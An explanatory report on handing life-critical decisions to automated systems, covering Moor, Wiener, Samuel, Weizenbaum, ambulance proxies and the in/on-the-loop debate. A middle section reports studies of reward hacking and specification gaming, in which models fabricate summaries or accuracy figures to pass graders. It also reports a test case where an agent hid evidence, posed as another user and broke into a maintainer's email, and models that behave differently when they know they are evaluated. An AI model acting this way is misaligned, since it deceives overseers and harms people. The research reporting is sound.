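# Delegating life-and-death decisions to automated systems, and how such systems misread human intentions

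## What it means to let a machine decide about human lives

Automated systems help make many decisions that people's lives depend on. Hospitals use formulas to rank patients for donor organs. Airliners carry software that can push the nose down while the pilot pulls it up, and armed forces use programs that propose targets. Delegation means giving a system the power to choose a course of action, whether or not a person can reverse it. A decision is life-critical if someone's survival can directly depend on it. Writers have warned since 1950 that a machine with this power may pursue something other than what people want, or may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Engineers, doctors and officers have continued to delegate decisions despite these warnings, often for good reasons.

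### Ability and power

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished two senses of "making a decision" and thought computers could do both. In the narrow sense, it means only selecting an option, as when someone picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes finding out what the options are, weighing them and choosing on that basis. A checkers program makes decisions in the broad sense when it looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it might reach and picks a move.

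Moor argued that a computer can make decisions even when humans are using it to do so. The common objection that only the humans decide, he replied, confuses the ability to make decisions, which is competence, with the power to make them, which depends on position and authority. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power to, and that person got it from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them, and a computer can stand in the same relation to the people who put it in charge. "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control," Moor wrote, and he worried that people who refused to call it deciding would underestimate how much control they were handing over.

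An automated system can have great ability and no power, or the reverse. A diagnostic program might outperform every doctor in a hospital and have no power, because the doctors are free to ignore it. A pressure switch that shuts down a boiler has complete power over one action and almost no ability. Competence alone therefore doesn't settle who should make the final decision, and a system's power to make it is no evidence that anyone tested the system's competence.

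### From advice to acting alone

People give machines this power in different degrees. A system with the least power only advises, as when a program suggests a drug and the doctor prescribes whatever she thinks best. A system with more power prepares an action but cannot carry it out until a person approves, which engineers and lawyers call having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A system with the most power acts alone. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report against autonomous weapons, applied the same terms to robots that select and attack targets, and called weapons that need no human input "out of the loop".

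A system that needs a person's approval stops if that person does nothing, whereas a system that a person only watches goes ahead, so a supervisor who is confused, busy or two seconds late has in effect consented. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a supervisor on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to matter. Some commanders want to move from approving to watching because approval takes time. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the North American Aerospace Defense Command, told a US Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop in order to decide "at the speed of relevance".

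These labels are imprecise, and DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Defense Department should drop them. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means all of driving, including steering and switching the device on, but on the loop if it means only the control of speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement, so a person who studies the evidence for an hour and a person who just clicks "yes" are both in the loop. The terms are still useful as a first description, but an account of a case should also include what the person could see, how long they had, and what the system did if they didn't respond.

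People can keep control of an automated system without having a veto over each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* credits the philosopher Kuflik with distinguishing between overriding a computer case by case and overriding it through periodic reviews. A hospital might let a program act alone for a month and then examine what it did. That can work well when errors are small and reversible, but the review comes too late to help a patient who dies in the first week.

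### Why delegate at all

The case for delegating rests on speed, consistency and the errors that tired people make. An incoming missile can leave less time than a person needs to understand what is happening, and a program applies the same rule to the last patient of a night shift as to the first. The philosopher Ladd, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought computers were better suited to fast, accurate processing over long unbroken periods, and people to work where surprises are likely. Even a flawed aid can help. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which students with a computer monitor responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for students without one, although the monitor missed or misreported 12 of the 100. The fair comparison is with people as they actually perform, and where a machine does better, refusing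 to delegate also leads to deaths. Moor saw a persuasive argument for not letting drivers override their computer-driven cars if those who did so caused many more accidents.

### An invented example: where to keep the ambulances

The following case is invented. A county gives a program the job of deciding where its ambulances wait between calls, and instructs it to minimise average response time. The program considers moving one vehicle from a village to the city. Over some period the move would save 1 minute on each of 900 city calls and add 12 minutes to each of 50 village calls:

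900 × 1 minute saved − 50 × 12 minutes added = 300 minutes saved

Moving the vehicle cuts the average wait across those 950 calls by about 19 seconds, so the program moves it. Nothing has malfunctioned, but a villager in cardiac arrest now waits 12 minutes longer and may die as a result.

A system's objective is whatever its makers built, told or trained it to achieve, in this case a low average response time. The county wants fewer people to die or suffer lasting harm. Average response time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. Jánošíková, Jankovič and colleagues (2021) studied station sites in Slovakia in *Coverage versus response time objectives in ambulance location*. They write that the main goal is to save as many people as possible, but that nobody can measure this while designing the system, so they use "surrogate optimization criteria" instead.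 Response time is a natural choice, but it counts every minute equally, and only about 27% of the patients in their data had the gravest conditions, such as stroke or cardiac arrest.

The average leaves out facts that determine whether the hypothetical move would cause more deaths overall. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (2025), a study of 3,723 cardiac arrest patients in an Amsterdam registry, found that each extra minute before the first electric shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive. If that rate holds over the whole delay and the ambulance brings the only defibrillator, 12 more minutes would cut a villager's chance roughly in half (0.94¹² ≈ 0.48), while one minute less would raise a city patient's chance by about 6%.

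Suppose one call in fifty is a cardiac arrest in both places, and all the patients start with equal chances. The city then has 18 such patients and the village has one, and the 18 small gains add up to about twice the village's loss. The move saves lives overall, though the village is worse off. Suppose instead that the city's calls are mostly minor and include only three arrests, while the village, with its older residents, also has three. Now the village loses about eight times what the city gains, but the program's sum is still 300 minutes.

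Researchers have proposed several better proxies. Some models maximise expected survival, which is closer to the real aim but requires someone to decide how much weight each class of patient gets. Others protect remote places directly. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021), which notes that ambulance models tend to favour densely populated areas, describes one that minimises the longest distance between an uncovered zone and its nearest station. That rule would probably keep the vehicle in the village, even in cases where moving it would save lives. NHS Providers' *the ambulance service understanding the new standards* explains that England's newer standards pair an average of seven minutes for life-threatening calls with a target for the 90th percentile, the time within which nine calls in ten get a response. Even this could fail the village in the invented county, because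 it allows a tenth of calls to run late and the 50 village calls are only about a twentieth of the total. Response time remains the most common measure in research on ambulance services, according to the review *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*.

Organisations run by people also chase proxies. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, studied what happened when the English government began publicly grading ambulance services on whether they reached 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Critics alleged that some services concentrated their vehicles in dense areas at the expense of rural patients. Some staff felt that saving a patient after arriving one second late counted as a failure. Bevan and Hamblin connect this with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, under which a statistical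 measure tends to lose its link with what it used to indicate once people use it to control behaviour. Still, a crude proxy can do real good on average even if it harms particular people. The number of services that met the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 in 2004–05, and falsified records explain only a small part of the gain.

### Five ways to depart from what people want

The later cases fall into five kinds of departure, some into more than one. The ambulance program is an example of a wrong objective. It perfectly carries out a faulty instruction, so better data or a faster computer would only help it lower the average more efficiently.

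A system can also have the right objective but a false picture of the world. If the county replaced its program with one that minimises deaths, but the map didn't show that a bridge was closed, the ambulance would wait on the wrong side of the river. Records can also be wrong. Bevan and Hamblin report that about a third of English services had altered response times by hand, and a program that used those records to place ambulances would have relied on journeys faster than any crew had made. The remedy in these cases is better evidence, or a second source that does not share the first one's faults.

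A system can also misread an instruction. A dispatcher types "hold unit 4", meaning that the vehicle should stay in the village, and the program takes it out of service. The program's aim and map may both be sound, and the failure is in the communication between the dispatcher and the program. This failure is easy to miss because the dispatcher believes she has already dealt with the problem.

In a fourth kind of case, the person's intention is clear and the system overrides it. The dispatcher sends the ambulance back to the village, and the program recalls it to the city because the average has gone up. To override is to set aside another party's decision, and a person can do it to a machine or a machine to a person. Neither is always more dangerous. A system that blocks a panicked command may save everyone on board, but it may kill them if it is relying on a broken sensor. Which party should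 prevail depends on who has better information at that moment, and the designer usually has to guess this years in advance.

In the last departure, a person approves a decision without making it. This is the hardest to see from outside because the human is present and the paperwork is in order. One cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Skitka distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it against other evidence. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised the same people's errors by 86.6%.

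An operator's approval can be meaningless even when she has no bias. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer quoted by Human Rights Watch, supported autonomous weapons but held that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Even an attentive operator ends up in that position if she has only ten seconds to decide, or no source of information besides the system. Suppose the invented county requires an official to approve every relocation, and she has forty to review before lunch. Her screen lists the change in average response time for each, so for this one it shows 19 seconds saved and nothing about the village.

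## Wiener's warning about machines that fight wars, and Samuel's reply

The ambulance program calculates correctly, but toward the wrong goal. Norbert Wiener feared the same fault in machines with authority over nuclear weapons. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He explained this fear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article adapted from a lecture. Four months later Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's learning checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal. Samuel was right about a good deal, but his reply does not refute Wiener's main argument.

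### The argument in four steps

Wiener began with a popular belief, that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. Many took this to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener rejected the belief and the comfort people drew from it. His case against letting machines decide on war runs as follows:

1. Machines that learn can outplay the people who designed them.
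2. They can act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so criticism may come too late to matter.
3. A machine that decides on nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it.
4. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and lose the country.

His evidence for the claim about outplaying came from checkers. The simplest programs gave each legal move a score, roughly of this form, and played the move that scored highest:

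score = w₁ × pieces gained + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × squares commanded

In a program that did not learn, the programmer chose the weights from experience, and they stayed the same from game to game. A learning program stopped playing from time to time to work out from its past games which weights were most closely associated with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs played markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

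The checkers result supports only a smaller claim, that a designer can write every line of a program and still fail to foresee what it will do. In Moor's later terms, the program has ability but almost no power, because it controls only its next move and a programmer who loses to it can still switch it off.

Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights as it learned, but its aim was fixed. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that a system learns if it changes how it turns inputs into outputs to do better by some "criterion of merit". In checkers the criterion is winning, and the players agree on what counts as a win. War has no agreed definition of winning, so somebody would have to invent one.

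Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would come to control the button in a nuclear war, and he suspected that simpler automata already played a part. The machines could not be trained on real wars, partly because weapons change so fast that the lessons would be out of date. They would have to learn from war games, as Wiener pointed out that commanders also do. But unlike a machine, which is guided only by the game's score, a commander already wants the country to survive the war.

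Suppose, to invent a case, that a war game awards 10 points for each enemy missile base destroyed and deducts 1 point for each home city lost. A first strike that destroys 40 bases and costs 30 cities earns:

40 × 10 − 30 × 1 = 370 points

Holding fire earns no points, so a machine that plays thousands of these games will become very good at first strikes. If the designers raise the penalty for a lost city to 100 points, the same strike scores −2,600 and the machine stops choosing it. But they have to think of this beforehand, and the score still leaves out famine and fallout. Programmers can check a checkers score against real games, but they could fully test a war score only by fighting a war.

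Wiener allowed that someone might write the right rules, but he worried that if they got the rules wrong, the machine could win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. Researchers have since had language models play war games, and a later section describes the results.

### Why a switch is not enough

An obvious answer is to put a person beside the machine with a switch. Wiener replied with a comparison from medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves, but his body sends him no signals about what position he is in, so he cannot stand up. Ataxia can disable a person as badly as paralysis does. In the same way, a supervisor needs information as well as a switch. If the machine works through its data faster than she can follow, she may not know until too late that she should have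 turned it off. (A supervisor can also receive false information, as crews at missile-warning stations have.)

Wiener also gave an example in which the harm builds slowly. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory fills up with bottles that nobody will buy, and although the owner could have switched it off at any time, he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A slow machine can therefore be as dangerous as a fast one if its owner is watching the wrong number and learns of the damage too late. The official who has to approve the invented county's ambulance moves is in the same position.

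Wiener compared machines like the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner asked, with the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man with a talisman that grants three wishes asks for £200. Soon afterwards an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father would have ruled this out if he had thought of it, but people don't list everything they take for granted when they ask for something. He also can't undo the harm. When he wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

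Wiener drew a rule from these cases for machines that people cannot usefully interrupt. Before starting one, people should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The rule applies only to such machines. When people can watch a system, understand it and reverse what it does, they can state its purpose badly at first and correct it later, as they do with most software, but they can do none of this in a nuclear war.

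Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. Slaveholders want a slave intelligent enough to help and subservient enough to obey, and he thought nobody could be completely both. He imagined clever Greek slaves who in practice ran the lives of their duller Roman masters. The comparison is partly right, since an owner who cannot follow a machine's reasoning cannot give it very precise orders. But the Greek slave had interests of his own and good reason to resent his master. Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would have either, which left his argument vulnerable to Samuel's reply.

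### Samuel's reply

In a September 1960 passage, abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He added that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

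Samuel knew the checkers program better than anyone, and he did not think it had escaped its programmer's control. He had written the procedure for revising its weights. The new weights followed from that procedure and the record of games, and anyone with enough patience could have calculated them by hand.

Samuel held this view for the next twenty years. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that some problems that seemed to need human intelligence should in fairness be given to machines. In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) replied that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. In one draft he complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer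 for man's failings".

In the same comments, Samuel surprisingly agreed with Wiener about the source of the danger. He quoted Wiener's 1952 statement that machines were dangerous because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any independent will, and wrote that this conclusion "is still valid".

### Does Wiener need the machine to have a will?

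So both men had written that machines have no will. Wiener's four steps don't require one, and neither does his bottle example. He encouraged the misunderstanding by discussing slaves and by recalling the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate mankind. But his warning about a war machine that wins on points while losing the country holds without those passages.

Wiener had made a similar argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he hoped that machines would free people from drudgery but worried that they would displace and dehumanise them. He also discussed the *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that the French friar Dominique Dubarle had imagined. Wiener was more afraid that a few people would use such a machine to control the rest than that it would seize power itself.

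Samuel's reply does not deal with a programmer who specifies the wrong purpose. A machine that faithfully carries out what its programmer specified in advance also carries out the programmer's mistakes. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions is a fair description of how this happens. If the owner tells the factory to maximise production, the factory should therefore buy more glass, run through the night and rent a second warehouse. Each step follows from the owner's stated intention by the owner's own rules, as Samuel said, but the owner still goes bankrupt.

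The claim that nothing comes out except what went in has a similar weakness. It is true in the sense that a theorem is already contained in its axioms, but mathematicians can know the axioms for centuries without knowing the theorem. Wiener made this point with a religious example in *God and Golem, Inc.* In *Paradise Lost*, God made the Devil and gave him all his abilities. Wiener argued that if God is less than omnipotent, their contest is real and God might lose it. The inventor of a checkers program is a very limited creator, and his program does beat him.

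Samuel's view still has a practical merit. If a machine's faults are human faults, people can find them in the specification and fix them, and talk of machines with minds of their own distracts from that search. Wiener could have accepted all of this. The two men disagree about whether people will find the fault before it does damage, and arguing about whether machines have wills cannot settle that question.

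Samuel also assumed that a programmer specifies the rules a machine uses to derive its subsidiary aims from its main one. Developers of current AI models do much less of this. They choose the training tasks and how to score the results, and training produces the rest.

### Specification gaming in trained models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. This is learning in Wiener's sense, with the grader as the criterion of merit. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in which a badly specified reward led a game-playing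 program to accumulate reward while doing worse on other measures of success.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested language models in eight situations that offered an unwanted route to a high score. In one, a model recording confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the program that grades the answers checks only each answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

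Every model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the situations, Grok 4 the most and two Claude models the least. They also compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that developers had trained further, mainly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The further-trained version gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. On average the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding situations and by 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

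Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training. The model whose later training relied mainly on imitating good examples took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while the one finished with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other details, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. In one run, a DeepSeek model had to build and evaluate a statistical model in five steps. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures. Its written reasoning described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time pressure. An explicit rationale appeared in 72% of such episodes.

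Smaller models show the same pattern when researchers control the training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a coding model learned shortcuts during training that carried over to a separate set of programming problems, where its rate of reward hacking rose from 4% before training to 41% after it.

Sometimes the scoring rules are plainly at fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 worked solutions used to train a programming model. About 19% of them passed their tests even though they behaved differently from the correct repair on a case that the task described. A model that learns from such examples is learning to score well without doing everything the task asked.

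Further training does not reliably repair this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. The models earned high rewards but scored badly on safety, and reinforcement learning failed to correct them. They were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned a high reward, and they settled into it before they came across the safe one. These were fairly small models in very simple worlds, so the result may not hold for larger systems.

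None of these percentages measures how often AI models cheat in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests, because the rates depend on the task and on how the testers set up the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. The comparisons before and after training are more informative because each uses the same test throughout, and their results mostly agree.

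The newest models have a mixed record on cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. But in December *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so developers can evidently reduce the problem when they work on it.

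Samuel would have expected this, and the studies of remedies partly support him. Thaman's simple changes to the test environment, such as removing the models' access to the grader's files, cut the rate of shortcuts by 88% without making the models worse at the tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the trick under study, and invalid sales fell almost to zero, but the same instruction achieved much less in the coding problems. They also point out that in real use, people would not know all the possible tricks in advance and so could not forbid them so precisely. Thaman adds that some models that took almost no shortcuts on the standard tasks took more on harder versions. Researchers made all these repairs after watching a model find the loophole in a setting where this did no harm, whereas Wiener's war machine would have no such trial before a real war.

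### Whose intentions?

Samuel thought that a machine's apparent intentions must be its programmer's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They started from the problem that if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader will behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching.

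To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what the grader would reward, even where the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

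The result is limited because these were unfinished versions of the model, and the documents themselves seem to have made honesty more prominent, which lowered the early version's rate in both conditions. Still, it is hard to fit into Samuel's scheme. The developers set up the grader, so in his sense they had put in everything that came out. But nobody specified, in advance or by any rule, that the model should side with the grader against the company's leaders. This can be explained without magic or a will, because the training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted, and a model that followed the reward did well.

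### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano has drawn the most alarming conclusion from this kind of evidence. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals of some kind would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

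*Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports an argument that starts from the same point as Wiener's. Christiano and Hinton consider training on human ratings a temporary band-aid, because it gives models an incentive to score highly and does not teach them to help people. Hinton pointed out that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. The measurements of specification gaming support this part of the warning well.

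They support the forecast much less. A model that hands in an empty file to pass a test is very different from one that defeats a government, and Christiano's estimate of even odds is one expert's judgement, which no experiment has tested. His forecast also assumes more than Wiener's warning, which requires only a machine that quickly carries out a bad instruction in a job where one mistake could be disastrous. A takeover requires systems that keep pursuing a goal while people try to stop them. That persistence would resemble, if only in behaviour, the will that Samuel denied machines have.

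Christiano gave an example of that pattern from a UK AI Security Institute test of Anthropic's Claude. As Field tells it, a Claude agent had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and the person who maintained the code stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody had told it to do this. Deceiving the maintainer was a subsidiary aim, in Samuel's sense, that served the challenge the testers had set. The case shows that an agent can work around a human obstacle without anyone having given it a will, though one test case can't show how often agents behave this way.

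The usual remedy is to improve the grading. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano was hopeful that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.

One difficulty is that people may lose the information they need to judge whether a remedy has worked. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano told his audience that systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. Unlike Wiener's supervisor, who could not keep up with the machine, an evaluator in this position has plenty of time, but the behaviour she sees may occur only because she is watching. Højmark and colleagues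 ran into this problem when they told models what the grader preferred. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user wanted.

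## Weizenbaum and Moor on decisions computers should never make

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people would catch a machine's mistakes in time. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that nobody should give a computer the work of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if it made no mistakes. In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor replied in 1979 that evidence should settle most questions about which decisions to give computers, and that people should keep only one kind of decision from them altogether.

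### Correct answers on the wrong basis

About ten years before the book, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation. It disturbed him how much other people read into it. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to an argument in three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons.
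2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because no language can describe some parts of human experience.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach in principle. But he thought that intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, however great it became, because a computer learns about the world through experience unlike a human being's. He was correcting McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who had read the book as saying that computers will never be clever enough. Other readers can easily misread the second step the same way.

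McCarthy also saw no objection to therapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He argued that a surgeon needs some distance to cut into living flesh, but that nobody should push patients into seeing themselves as mere objects, which he feared a computer therapist would necessarily do. Researchers could test this prediction by asking patients, but Weizenbaum offered no such evidence.

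Buchanan also doubted the argument's first step, because elections treat voters as anonymous units, and should. He added that, taken to the extreme, the argument implies that the worst human decision-maker is preferable to the best possible program.

### Programs that nobody understands

The book's ninth chapter is about programs too complex for anyone to understand. Weizenbaum had already described such programs in a *Science* article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). Some programs, he explained, rest on a theory that a user can check. Unless the algebra program Mathlab has a bug, for example, anyone who thinks its answer is wrong is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics. But governments and armed forces also relied on enormous patchworks that teams of programmers had built over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and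 no person or small group could still understand how it worked. His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games.

Weizenbaum argued that decisions come to depend on rules that nobody knows explicitly, and that these rules become almost impossible to change because any large change is likely to stop the whole system working. In the MIT thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) added that the less people can understand a system, the more they have to take its results on faith.

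Weizenbaum worried most that nobody would answer for the results. Policy makers would believe that they were deciding, while no human was responsible for "what the machine says". His father used to end arguments with the words "it is written", but Weizenbaum could then read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author whom anyone could imagine and disagree with in this way.

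One military example in the book fits this account less well than he thought. When the US government secretly bombed Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers converted true reports of the strikes into false ones for officials who were not in on the secret. Somebody had ordered that conversion and somebody had programmed it, so the people responsible knew what the machine was doing and could still hide behind it. Another example, which the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* lecture notes retell, involves no incomprehensible program. Scientists who wanted to end the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum used the phrase "the imperialism of instrumental reason" for this habit of looking for a more effective means and no longer asking whether the end is right.

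Buchanan agreed that programs were hard to understand, but thought programmers could make them less dangerous by having them show their reasoning from problem to solution and letting users question their assumptions. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and stays willing to override them. Buchanan had a stake in this answer because he had helped build MYCIN, a medical program that could explain its reasoning and that became Moor's main example.

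### Moor's reply

Moor held that only evidence can show how well a computer makes a given kind of decision. The program DENDRAL, for instance, could match the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules, but in most of chemistry it performed like a novice or worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought neither side had the evidence for its forecast.

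The evidence people need to judge a decision maker's competence depends on the decision. Some decisions, such as which horse to bet on, have clear standards, so a bettor who regularly picks winners has shown competence even if he can't explain his choices. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so anyone evaluating the grading has to look at the reasons for individual marks. Inspecting a program's inner workings can also help, but Moor did not think it essential, since people judge one another's competence without such inspection.

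MYCIN advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. Doctors often have to prescribe these drugs before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, and few of them are specialists. The program prompted the doctor for test results, allergies, and the state of the patient's kidneys and liver, and applied more than 200 rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion. The doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. Experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment, so the standards for judging its advice are partly fuzzy. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

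That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts accept each other's advice. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN with five Stanford specialists on ten cases of meningitis. Assessors who did not know which advice came from the program accepted 65% of its recommendations and between 42.5% and 62.5% of the specialists'. This strongly supports Moor's approach, although the study measured other experts' approval rather than patients' recovery.

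Moor then turned to Weizenbaum's claim that computers' decisions rest on unacceptable bases. "Bases" might mean the computer's inner workings or the reasons it can give, and Moor found no proof that either must always be unacceptable. Weizenbaum had compared computers to outsiders judging a culture they don't belong to. Moor replied that this "confuses lack of information with lack of competence". A visiting doctor may know more medicine than anyone in the community, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be very good at treating one. He wrote that a computer could at least conceivably support its legal judgments with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

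Moor's test for fuzzy decisions has become harder to apply since he wrote. MYCIN drew its explanations from the same rules that produced its advice, so a doctor who checked the explanation was checking the decision. A language model can write a fluent justification for a choice it reached in some other way. Even full knowledge of a program's design may not help. In an example from the University of St Andrews lecture notes *What computers shouldn't do*, a person may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move.

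### Three maxims and one prohibition

A computer's competence to make a decision does not determine whether it should make it, so Moor considered three general rules for keeping decisions from computers. He found each plausible but rejected all three as universal rules.

| Computers should never make decisions that ... | Why the rule is attractive | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| humans want to make | People value the freedom to run their own lives, down to which shoe to put on first | A medical program that would save many more lives than doctors who want to decide |
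| humans can make more competently | Nobody wants a worse decision about life or death | Factory work or long space travel so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence |
| humans cannot override | People fear losing control | Computer-driven cars, if accidents soar whenever drivers intervene |

These counterexamples are all hypothetical. They show that a rule could have exceptions, but someone still has to establish that a real system is one of them. The aircraft cases later in this report include a calculation of when people should be able to override the system. The rule about competence also holds up better in life-critical work than the table suggests. A factory can accept slightly worse decisions to spare its own workers, but a hospital that did so would be shifting the harm to its patients.

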